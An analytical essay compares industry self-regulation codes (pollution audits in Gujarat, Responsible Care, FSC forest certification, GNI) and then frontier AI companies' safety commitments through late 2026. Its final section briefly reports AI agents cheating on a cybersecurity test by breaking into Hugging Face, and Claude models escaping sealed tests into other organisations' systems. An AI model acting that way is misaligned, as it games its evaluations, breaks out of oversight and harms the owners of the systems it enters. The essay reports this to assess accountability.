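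Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test an alternative. Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

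The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year they also tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

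Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. For airborne particles, these plants' auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the limits, while the colleges found about 56 per cent. At plants with assigned auditors, the auditors reported about 67 per cent and the colleges found about 62 per cent.

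In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The difference was therefore not the result of better auditors replacing worse ones.

Pollution also fell, though not everywhere. About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others (a standard deviation measures how widely plants' readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

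All the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's pattern of enforcement explains this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 10 per cent when pollution was just above the limit. More honest audits changed what plants did only where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty they feared.

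Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors jumped just when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. The experiment also lasted only two years, and in a longer one the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported this one, credits the research with improving Gujarat's audit system.

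An industry association could copy much of this by paying auditors out of members' fees, assigning them at random and rechecking some of their work. None of the three codes assigns auditors or pays them from a common fund. An association could not easily copy the regulator's power to cut off a plant's electricity, however, and without that power the more honest reports might have changed little.

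Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers, which is the nearest equivalent to the colleges' rechecks. Assurance Services International does this for the FSC, but according to Perspective it mainly checks how certifiers classify what they find, and does not systematically ask why the same failures recur. Audit reports can also be hard to interpret. Auditors recorded no minor failures at one company in Southeast Asia in 2013, ten in each of 2015 and 2016, and 28 in 2017. The company may have got worse, or the auditors may have looked harder in 2017, when they carried out a full audit instead of the lighter annual one.

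### Responsible Care before and after 2005

Responsible Care's switch to compulsory certification in 2005 allows a direct test of outside auditing. Researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how members' plants changed after 2005 with how other chemical plants changed over the same period. This separates the effect of auditing from improvements across the whole industry and from the fact that members polluted more to begin with. The method works if the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the new rule.

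In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no detectable average effect on emissions, a result that held under several different assumptions.

A preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) covered 935 plants. Average toxic air releases at members' plants fell from about 190,000 pounds a year before the rule to 120,000 after it, while those at other plants fell from about 98,000 pounds to 80,000. Members cut far more in pounds, but they had more to cut, and a few very large polluters dominate these averages. Relative to its starting level, the typical member's plant cut its releases by about 46 per cent and the typical outsider's by about 50 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

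After controlling for government inspections and lasting differences between plants, the draft estimated a proportional rise of about 5 per cent, with a margin of error from a 12 per cent fall to a 25 per cent rise.

The simplest explanation is that auditing a company's procedures changes little. The auditors had no emissions target to enforce, so there was no reason to expect emissions to be much lower.

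It is also possible that the audits helped, but too little to detect. The draft counted every plant of a certified company as certified, although auditors visited only a sample. If they visited one plant in four, and those plants cut their releases by 20 per cent as a result while the others changed nothing, the average cut would be 5 per cent, well within the draft's margin of error. The studies are therefore evidence against a large effect across the industry, but not against a useful effect at the plants that auditors visited.

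The code may also have pushed plants outside it to improve, which would hide part of its benefit. King and Lenox recognised this possibility in their own comparison. It is unlikely to explain much, because those plants' emissions were falling long before the auditors arrived. In the draft, the typical plant's releases in 2010 were more than 50 per cent below their 1996 level, allowing for other influences.

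Certification may have taken time to work. In the draft, the estimated effect on members' emissions moves from a slight increase in 2005 to a reduction of about 12 per cent by 2010. However, the recession of 2008 and 2009 may have affected members' large plants differently from smaller ones, and the published study, which covers the same years, reports no average effect.

None of this shows whether auditing changed which companies belonged to the code. The draft left out plants that moved between member and non-member companies, to keep the two groups separate. If some of the companies that left the Council in those years did so to avoid the auditors, the code may have lost some of its worst performers, but the comparison would not show it.

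### Too few accidents to count

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, ran the same kind of test on accidents at 1,136 plants belonging to 566 companies. They also found no significant effect, but serious accidents are so rare that this result is much less informative than the one on emissions.

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), an earlier version of the study, covers 1,460 plants that had only 150 serious accidents in 16 years. Members' plants had 32 of these in the ten years before the rule and 23 in the six years after it, so their yearly average rose from 3.2 to 3.8. The yearly average for other plants barely changed, from 5.9 to 6.0.

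The members' accident rate over the whole period was 0.81 per 100 plants a year. The estimated effect of certification was an increase of 0.09, with a margin of error from a decrease of about 0.44 to an increase of about 0.62. Certification could therefore have halved the number of accidents without the study detecting it.

Li and colleagues suggest that preventing accidents was already in companies' own interest, so companies did not need auditors to make them do it. They also found that membership of Responsible Care as a whole did not significantly reduce accidents between 1995 and 2010. The benefit that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found for the years up to 2001 may have faded, or other companies may have caught up.

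Government inspectors seem to have had more influence. In the 2014 version, plants had fewer accidents in the years after safety inspections and fines. This probably overstates the inspectors' effect, because accidents trigger inspections, and a plant that has just had a rare accident is unlikely to have another soon, whether or not an inspector comes.

### Mixed results for ISO 14001

The Council modelled its certification on the environmental standard ISO 14001, which researchers have studied for longer. Vidovic and colleagues review that research in their draft. The earliest studies were favourable but weak. One surveyed only certified companies, so it had no comparison group. In others, the managers who judged the results of certification had probably helped decide whether to seek it.

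Better studies disagree on whether certified plants reduce their emissions more than uncertified ones. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, followed both groups over time and found that certified plants did. Michael Toffel reached the same conclusion in 2006 with a different method of choosing comparable plants. But King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, found that certified plants improved slightly less, if anything. They concluded that a certificate mainly shows customers and others that a plant is working on its management system, and is a poor guide to whether emissions are falling.

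Differences in who seeks a certificate could explain part of the disagreement. Toffel and, in 2009, Michael Russo both found better results among companies that adopted the standard early. Both suggested that environmental leaders move first because they want to stand out. Companies that sought a certificate later because Ford or General Motors demanded one may have cared more about having it than about their emissions. Russo also found that emissions fell further the longer a plant had been certified, which is consistent with a real effect that builds up slowly.

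The Responsible Care studies can better separate the effect of auditing from the kind of company that volunteers for it. Companies generally choose whether and when to adopt ISO 14001, so certification often reflects something about their managers. After 2005 the Council required every member to be certified. Members could still leave, but those that stayed did not choose when to be certified. The Responsible Care results are also less encouraging than Potoski and Prakash's.

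### Measuring what happens in certified forests

The FSC's rules cover more of what companies do on the ground, so its audits are more likely to change conduct. Researchers can use satellite images and animal counts to test this without relying on the auditors.

In *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (2018), Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter used difference-in-differences to compare tree loss in certified Mexican forests with tree loss in similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. They found no evidence that FSC certification reduced deforestation.

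The result is limited evidence against certification, because certified forests may have been losing few trees to begin with. A forest owner who plans to sell timber for decades has little reason to clear the land. If a forest would have lost 0.2 per cent of its trees a year without a certificate, certification could save at most that 0.2 per cent a year. Satellite images of tree loss also show little about many other things the standard covers, such as workers' safety or the condition of streams. Still, the finding matters because many buyers associate the label with saving tropical forests.

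The evidence on wildlife is more favourable. Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, placed automatic cameras in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, some certified and some not. The cameras took about 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species. Mammals appeared more often in the certified concessions, and the gap was widest for species weighing more than 10 kilograms, including forest elephants and gorillas. Rodents and other small animals made up a larger share of the wildlife in the uncertified concessions.

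Hunting is the likely reason. Logging roads let hunters into parts of the forest that were hard to reach, and large animals suffer most because they carry more meat and breed slowly. Certified companies can reduce the damage by closing old roads, checking vehicles and giving their workers other sources of meat. An auditor can check all of these measures much more easily than a general rule to "protect wildlife".

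The photographs do not depend on the auditors' judgement, which makes this some of the best evidence for any of the three codes. At least one of the researchers worked for WWF, which has long supported the FSC, but that could not change what the cameras recorded. The sample is weaker, because it covers only fourteen concessions, and those that sought a certificate may already have had better managers or fewer hunters nearby. Photographs from the same forests before certification would show how much of the difference already existed.

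## Pressure from campaigners, buyers, rival codes and lawmakers

An audit changes little unless somebody outside the company acts on the result. In Gujarat the regulator acted on audit results, and the plants that cut their pollution were the ones with the most to fear from the regulator. Industry codes seldom have such a regulator behind them, so they depend on other outside pressure.

Campaigners can damage a company's reputation, and often its competitors' reputations. Buyers can take their orders elsewhere. A rival code can offer the company another label to show the same buyers, perhaps one that is easier to earn. Governments can threaten new laws or enforce existing ones more strictly. These pressures often work together. In the 1990s, for example, campaigners picketed American home-improvement shops because the shops could change what they bought from logging companies.

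### What one company's accident costs the others

If companies in an industry share a reputation, one firm's accident should hurt the others, and the effect can be measured in share prices. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied how investors reacted to other chemical companies when one had an accident. King also studied Responsible Care with Lenox.

They searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 for fires, explosions and leaks, and found 359 possible accidents. They could establish the date, size, place and responsible company for 123. They then dropped 15 that injured nobody, 15 that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal, because it was so extreme. They compared the remaining 92 accidents with the share prices of 735 companies that had chemical operations.

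The study estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then measured the difference between their actual and expected price over the five days after an accident. For example, if a company's shares usually match the market but fall by 0.5 per cent while the market rises by 1 per cent, the loss is 1.5 percentage points relative to the expected change.

The company that had the accident lost about 1 per cent on average, and considerably more if a worker died. Losses at other companies in the same industry changed over time.

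| Period | Share of the data | Loss at other companies after an average accident |
|---|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980 to 1984) | 4 per cent | About 0.3 per cent |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985 to 1989) | 17 per cent | About 1.1 per cent |
| After Responsible Care began (1990 to 2000) | 79 per cent | Negligible |

For a company worth $2 billion, a 1.1 per cent loss caused by another company's accident is $22 million. Barnett and King think companies were more worried about another very large accident, and they don't claim that losses of this size led companies to write the code.

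The figure for the early 1980s is uncertain because 4 per cent of the data is only about four accidents. The later fall is based on more data. It could still reflect the public slowly forgetting Bhopal, but the number of days since the disaster had no significant effect when Barnett and King added it to their model.

Barnett and King also found that the benefit came mainly from smaller losses after accidents at companies in the association. Before Responsible Care, other firms lost about 0.8 percentage points more after an accident at a member company than after an accident elsewhere. This extra loss disappeared after 1989. Once they allowed for that, they found no significant change in losses after accidents at companies outside the association.

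Responsible Care protected the shares of companies that had never joined as much as those of members that paid for the programme, so it left the free-rider problem unsolved. Barnett and King suggest that large chemical companies, which buy from one another, may have pressed their suppliers to take part, but admit that the evidence is a few anecdotes.

### Reassurance without improvement

Barnett and King think investors probably became calmer because of communication. Cleaner plants do not explain the change, since King and Lenox had found that members cut their toxic releases no faster than outsiders. The first code required companies to tell their neighbours about the risks of a plant and respond to their concerns. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he had lost his earlier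 fears, although he still expected accidents.

Such outreach can soften the reaction. An investor who already knows that a plant handles dangerous gas learns little from a small leak. The association can also supply facts quickly after an accident, partly through Chemtrec, a service it expanded after Bhopal that connects emergency crews with experts on the chemicals involved.

This explanation is an inference, because Barnett and King did not measure how much any company communicated. Safer plants could also explain the pattern. If Finger and Gamper-Rabindran are right that Responsible Care reduced accidents, investors may have had good reason to treat an accident at a member's plant as bad luck instead of a sign of wider problems. Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, so they cannot show whether investors were right to stay calm.

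A code may relieve the pressure on an industry whether or not its members behave better. If an accident at one member no longer harms the others, they have less reason to police that member. The code could then stagnate because it had relieved the pressure, which was what its founders most wanted.

The outreach still had some value. Neighbours who know what a plant stores are better prepared for a leak, and emergency crews with expert advice may save lives. But these benefits are separate from lower emissions, and an association that advertises them can easily give the impression that it has also cut emissions.

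### How campaigns against shops created buyers

In the late 1980s, journalists and environmental groups began to criticise shops for the wood they sold. Synnott points out that logging companies were used to criticism, but well-established retailers were not. To earn the seal of approval in Friends of the Earth's first *Good Wood Guide*, a company had to avoid tropical timber entirely, so a shop could not satisfy the campaigners by finding a better tropical supplier. Manufacturers' own labels did not help either, because nobody could check them.

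In August 1991 B&Q published a policy on the timber it would buy. A couple of weeks earlier, the owner of a logging company in Bolivia had told Synnott that he bitterly opposed certification. His company was then cutting its most accessible mahogany as fast as possible. The two events convinced Synnott that pressure from buyers could influence logging in forests that governments failed to control.

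The main American target was Home Depot, the world's largest timber retailer. In 1991 the campaign group Rainforest Action Network (RAN) began pressing it to stop selling plywood made from lauan, a tropical wood. According to Rainforest Relief, another campaign group, Home Depot vice-president Mark Eisen pushed the company to sell more certified wood, but it dropped the effort after he left around 1994. RAN returned in 1997, this time over redwood. The protests of October 1998 came partly because Home Depot had broken a promise it made to campaigners a year earlier, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies at Swarthmore College.

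Groups as different as the Sierra Club and Earth First! joined the campaign. It held five national days of action between 1997 and 1999, according to Multinational Monitor. Activists picketed 150 shops. *'Good wood' labeling*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes some climbing down from the roofs on ropes or chaining themselves to piles of old-growth timber. A shareholder resolution calling on Home Depot to phase out wood from old-growth forests also won 11 per cent support, according to Trillium Asset Management, which helped to file it.

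Three months later, in August 1999, Home Depot's chief executive, Arthur Blank, promised to stop selling wood from endangered areas by the end of 2002 and to give preference to certified wood. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Lowe's and IKEA, the next-largest buyers, had also made commitments within a year.

The campaigners had chosen a major lumber buyer, Home Depot. Herrera, in *RAN30*, RAN's account of its first 30 years, puts the company's share of the world's lumber market at close to 10 per cent. That figure comes from the campaigners, but Home Depot was certainly large enough to influence forest owners who would have ignored a picket, because they could lose it as a customer.

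Home Depot later reported that it had cut its purchases of Indonesian lauan by 70 per cent and was buying its redwood from two companies committed to sustainable forestry. RAN called the progress "impressive" but said the company had failed to lead the market away from old-growth wood, according to the trade journal TTJ. Neither change necessarily helped the FSC, since a company can buy less from Indonesia by buying uncertified wood elsewhere.

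### From the shop to the forest

Retailer demand does not guarantee that a forest company will stay in a code. Lawson and Cashore, in *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification* (2003), studied J.D. Irving, a family-owned Canadian company that managed more than two million hectares of woodland. It was one of the first North American forest companies to support the FSC, and it announced certification of land in New Brunswick in October 1998 and in Maine in June 2000.

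Home Depot was one of Irving's customers and influenced its thinking. The two companies had been in contact since 1993, but Home Depot's public promise cannot have caused the first certificate, which came ten months earlier. Irving also wanted to answer critics of its logging and stand out from competitors.

Irving later withdrew its support for the FSC in the Maritimes, Canada's Atlantic provinces, but kept it in the north-eastern United States. The forests are similar, and Lawson and Cashore attribute the difference to local politics. In the Maritimes, opponents of pesticide spraying believed that officials had shut them out of decisions for decades. Some of Irving's strongest critics joined the group drafting the FSC's regional standard. The group worked by consensus and had agreed on few procedures for breaking deadlocks. Irving came to feel excluded and left.

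In the north-eastern United States, environmental groups had already worked with forest companies on problems such as the break-up and sale of large estates. Early in the FSC process, they agreed clear rules for making decisions, and one company that had held a certificate since 1993 acted as a mediator.

Lawson and Cashore partly derived their hypotheses from Irving's history, so the case illustrates their explanation but cannot test it. It does show that pressure from buyers can conflict with pressure from campaigners. Demand from buyers gave Irving a reason to join the FSC, but the campaigners who had helped create that demand wanted rules that Irving would not accept.

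### Rival forest labels

The forest industry also answered the FSC with its own labels. In the United States, the American Forest and Paper Association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). In Canada, the pulp and paper association contributed to a standard published by the Canadian Standards Association. Both drew on International Organization for Standardization (ISO) management systems, so they started closer to Responsible Care than to the FSC. Another rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification Schemes (PEFC), endorses national labels.

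A rival label can weaken or strengthen a code, depending on what buyers accept. Suppose a shop wants certified wood, and a forest owner can get an FSC certificate for $100,000 a year or an industry label for $40,000. If the shop accepts both, the owner has good reason to choose the cheaper one, and the FSC loses a supplier. If someone then publishes a comparison showing that the industry label involves no outside audits, the shop may refuse it, and the label would have to add audits or lose members.

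In the United States, the SFI similarly tightened many of its flexible rules, gave outsiders some say in its policies and introduced third-party certification. Lawson and Cashore write that these changes seem to have made it more credible with leading retailers and some conservation groups that had originally supported only the FSC.

The sociologist Christine Overdevest compared forest labels in the United States, Sweden and Finland between 1995 and 2005. She concluded that public benchmarking, in which people compare the labels' requirements side by side, had pushed the industry labels to adopt stricter requirements. An industry association can dismiss a campaigner's general complaint more easily than a table showing that its label lacks a rule that a rival label has.

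All three countries are rich and have large forest industries that sell to customers who care about labels, so the result may not hold where buyers pay less attention. Stricter labels, including FSC's, also don't prove that companies manage forests better.

Competition led the FSC to make some of its principles easier for industry to accept. As the SFI improved, retailers also had less reason to insist on the FSC. The gap between the labels therefore narrowed from both sides. The net effect on forests depends on how much land each label covered. If an industry label covers 50 million hectares and the FSC covers 10 million, a small improvement in the first may outweigh a small weakening of the second.

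The Maritimes are a clearer example of a weak standard taking support from stronger ones. The FSC never won wide support from landowners or large forest companies there. The Canadian Standards Association's label required relatively high commitments, but it lacked strong backing from environmental groups and was not well known abroad. Most large companies instead chose ISO 14001, which has no rules on forest management. In South Korea, too, most of the certified managers who left the FSC moved to a rival label.

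A stricter label therefore needs customers who know how it differs from weaker ones. Campaigners can explain the difference, but a shop that has promised only to prefer "certified" wood can keep its promise by buying under whichever label is cheapest for its suppliers.

### When promises to regulators change conduct

Governments can put pressure on companies before any law exists, as the hearings on Yahoo did to GNI's founders. They can also reward companies that promise to regulate themselves. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, for example, exempts workplaces from routine inspections if they run comprehensive safety programmes and have low injury rates.

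Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied a similar arrangement at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the agency's Audit Policy, a company can receive a lower penalty if it systematically monitors its own compliance and reports the violations it finds. Toffel and Short examined whether regulators can learn anything useful about a plant from its promise to do so.

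A promise is useful in this way only if a badly run plant would find it expensive to copy. Many voluntary programmes fail this test. The EPA's WasteWise programme let companies decide how much time and money to invest. Another, Performance Track, offered members flags, vehicle signs and motivational posters regardless of their results. The Audit Policy was more demanding, because a company had to look for its own violations and admit to them.

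Toffel and Short examined plants regulated under the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. On average, plants that committed to policing themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. Both effects were strong among plants with clean records. For plants with a history of violations, Toffel and Short found no evidence of better conduct, and regulators did not significantly reduce their scrutiny.

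These results are more encouraging than those of most research on voluntary programmes, but companies chose whether to take part. Plants that were already improving their equipment may have been more willing to disclose violations. The results also suggest that self-policing does least for the plants that most need to improve. If the same is true of industry codes, a promise from a company with a poor record is weak evidence that its conduct will change.

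In a further study, published in 2010, Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were again less likely to follow through. The researchers concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

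The two studies leave regulators with a problem, because fewer inspections are a reward for self-policing, but close surveillance helps make self-policing work. A regulator that inspects each of 100 plants once a year could visit the 30 best every other year and use the 15 visits it saves each year on the other 70. If it cut those 15 visits from its budget instead, the best plants would face less scrutiny and the weaker plants would face no more than before.

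Close surveillance may also explain part of the success of the nuclear operators' institute, whose members knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut them down.

### After the founding crisis

A company that signed up to a code to escape a scandal may lose interest once customers and politicians do. Home Depot's first attempt to sell more certified wood ended when one manager left. After the 1999 promise, Trillium Asset Management met senior managers every year to discuss how the company was carrying out its policy, so at least one investor was still asking questions after the protests ended.

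The policy seems to have changed little. In an undated critique, NRDC, an American environmental group, says Home Depot still promises to avoid wood from "endangered regions" in its 1999 wording, without defining the term or committing to FSC certification. NRDC was part of the original campaign, so it is not a neutral judge, but a policy that leaves its main term undefined is hard to enforce. If this account is right, the campaign did not secure Home Depot as a lasting buyer of FSC wood, although the company has kept its promise on paper.

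The FSC kept growing for more than a decade after the campaign, so the end of the protests alone cannot explain the later plateau. Because campaigners had votes in the FSC, they could also propose stricter rules without waiting for a new scandal, as they did for intact forests. The FSC lost some of this internal pressure when Greenpeace International left, though other environmental groups stayed.

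The overhaul of Responsible Care came 18 years after Bhopal, and Barnett and King's results help explain the delay. Investors were already calmer by the 1990s, so pressure for outside auditors had to come from groups that the earlier version had not satisfied, such as the carmakers.

GNI also outlived the crisis that produced it. It continued to assess companies after the threat of a law had faded, and most of its growth in company membership came about a decade after the Yahoo hearings. A second crisis, the Snowden revelations, changed what companies could publish but did not give assessors access to more information.

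GNI has had no equivalent of Home Depot. Wood buyers can look for a label, and a retailer can refuse to stock wood without one, but users of an email service rarely learn how the company answered a government's demand, and much of the evidence is confidential. Users who can't tell a careful company from a careless one have little reason to switch, so GNI depends more than the FSC does on its own members and on lawmakers to keep up the pressure.

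## What frontier AI companies have promised since 2023

Frontier AI companies made their first joint safety promises in July 2023, when seven of them, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Companies have since made several more rounds of promises, and Anthropic has withdrawn part of one.

| Date | Promise | Companies | Who checks |
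|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | 7, later 16 | Nobody |
| From September 2023 | Companies' own safety frameworks | Each writes its own | Mostly the company itself |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 at first | No outside check required |
| September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators the company chooses |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | 6 | An external auditor the company hires |
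| 9 November 2026 | Paris Declaration | 9 | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |

### The White House commitments of 2023

The 2023 commitments covered product safety, security and public trust. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. In addition, they agreed to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on each model's limits, and research harm to society.

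At first the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any on the market. A company whose best model was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4 could have released a better one without the commitments applying, as long as it didn't surpass the strongest models available. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best, so the commitments covered more models as well as more companies. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

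Neither the White House nor the companies set up any way to monitor compliance. Outside researchers made the first systematic check two years later.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. One question was whether the company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. The researchers collected what each company had published by 31 December 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and awarded a point only where the company's own documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

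The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had much less time than the others.

The top six were then the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association. This doesn't show that the Forum improved their conduct, because four of them founded it the month they signed the commitments. Also, companies with large safety teams are more likely both to join such a group and to publish safety documents.

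The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The results section gives 22.9 per cent, but only 17 fits the scores it lists for individual companies.) Only Anthropic mentioned a programme against insider threats. The second-weakest area was rewards for reporting flaws, with an average of 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

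The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half the companies made no models that produce either and scored well by default. Some of the wording was also so loose that almost any effort counted. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse material.

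Like Ranking Digital Rights' scores for internet companies, these scores measure what companies publish, which is only loosely related to what they do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and that describing security measures in detail could help attackers. But for each question on the security of model weights, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

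The scores also don't show how much the companies changed. Every company reported what its models can do, which it would have done anyway to sell them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for the eight that followed, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary practices were already closer to the commitments. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the promise may have had little depth for the companies that kept it best. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did about it and whether they would have done it anyway.

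### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, went further. Sixteen companies signed them at an international summit, including firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.

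Some companies already had such frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework just before the Seoul summit. All three work in broadly the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. Once a model has the ability or comes close to it, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before it continues to develop or deploy the model.

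On paper, this was a large advance on the promises of 2023, because a company that followed its framework might have to stop work on a valuable product. But each company sets its own threshold, as under Responsible Care.

The promise to stop was the hardest for companies to keep unconditionally. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026 and dropped its earlier pledge. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

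The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But a pledge that depends on having a large lead applies least when the race is close, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If three companies are within a few months of each other and each has the same exception, none of them has to stop, however dangerous the next model looks.

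The rewrite weakened Anthropic's rule, but the checking improved. The company now publishes Risk Reports, and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of them. Phillips described a similar pattern in Responsible Care before 2002, although in that case the law had caught up with the code, whereas Anthropic loosened its own rule.

### The break-ins and the promises of September 2026

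In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They had been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed tests and entered other organisations' systems. The research groups METR and Redwood Research documented the Hugging Face case, and METR then began to investigate the Anthropic case.

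The break-ins quickly led to new promises. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and pledged to bring independent evaluators into his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September, promising evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

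The White House accord followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the one-page text, which sets out four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
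- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports of both.

Most of this is a management-system standard and sets no level of safety. The exception is a requirement that the controls ensure models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". An outsider could in principle tell whether a company had achieved that. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links this wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, so here the break-ins directly shaped the rule.

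The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties and no agency to supervise compliance, names no auditors and sets no standard for their tests, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. It covers six companies, fewer than the 2023 commitments, and does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which signed then.

The auditor is the accord's main addition to how companies are checked, and also its vaguest part. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, notes that companies choose their own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the text does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and an auditor might assess controls it had helped to design. Desai's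 firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter definitions, but the text does leave these points undefined.

The accord added to a loose federal approach. In June 2026 Trump had ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In August officials discussed frontier rules with the leading companies, but Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

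### Deadlines for the accord

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates set when officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026. Each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same day, which is a weaker commitment than the others.

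Companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts work in early January may have no agreed standards to audit against. The dates still make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January which companies have named an auditor.

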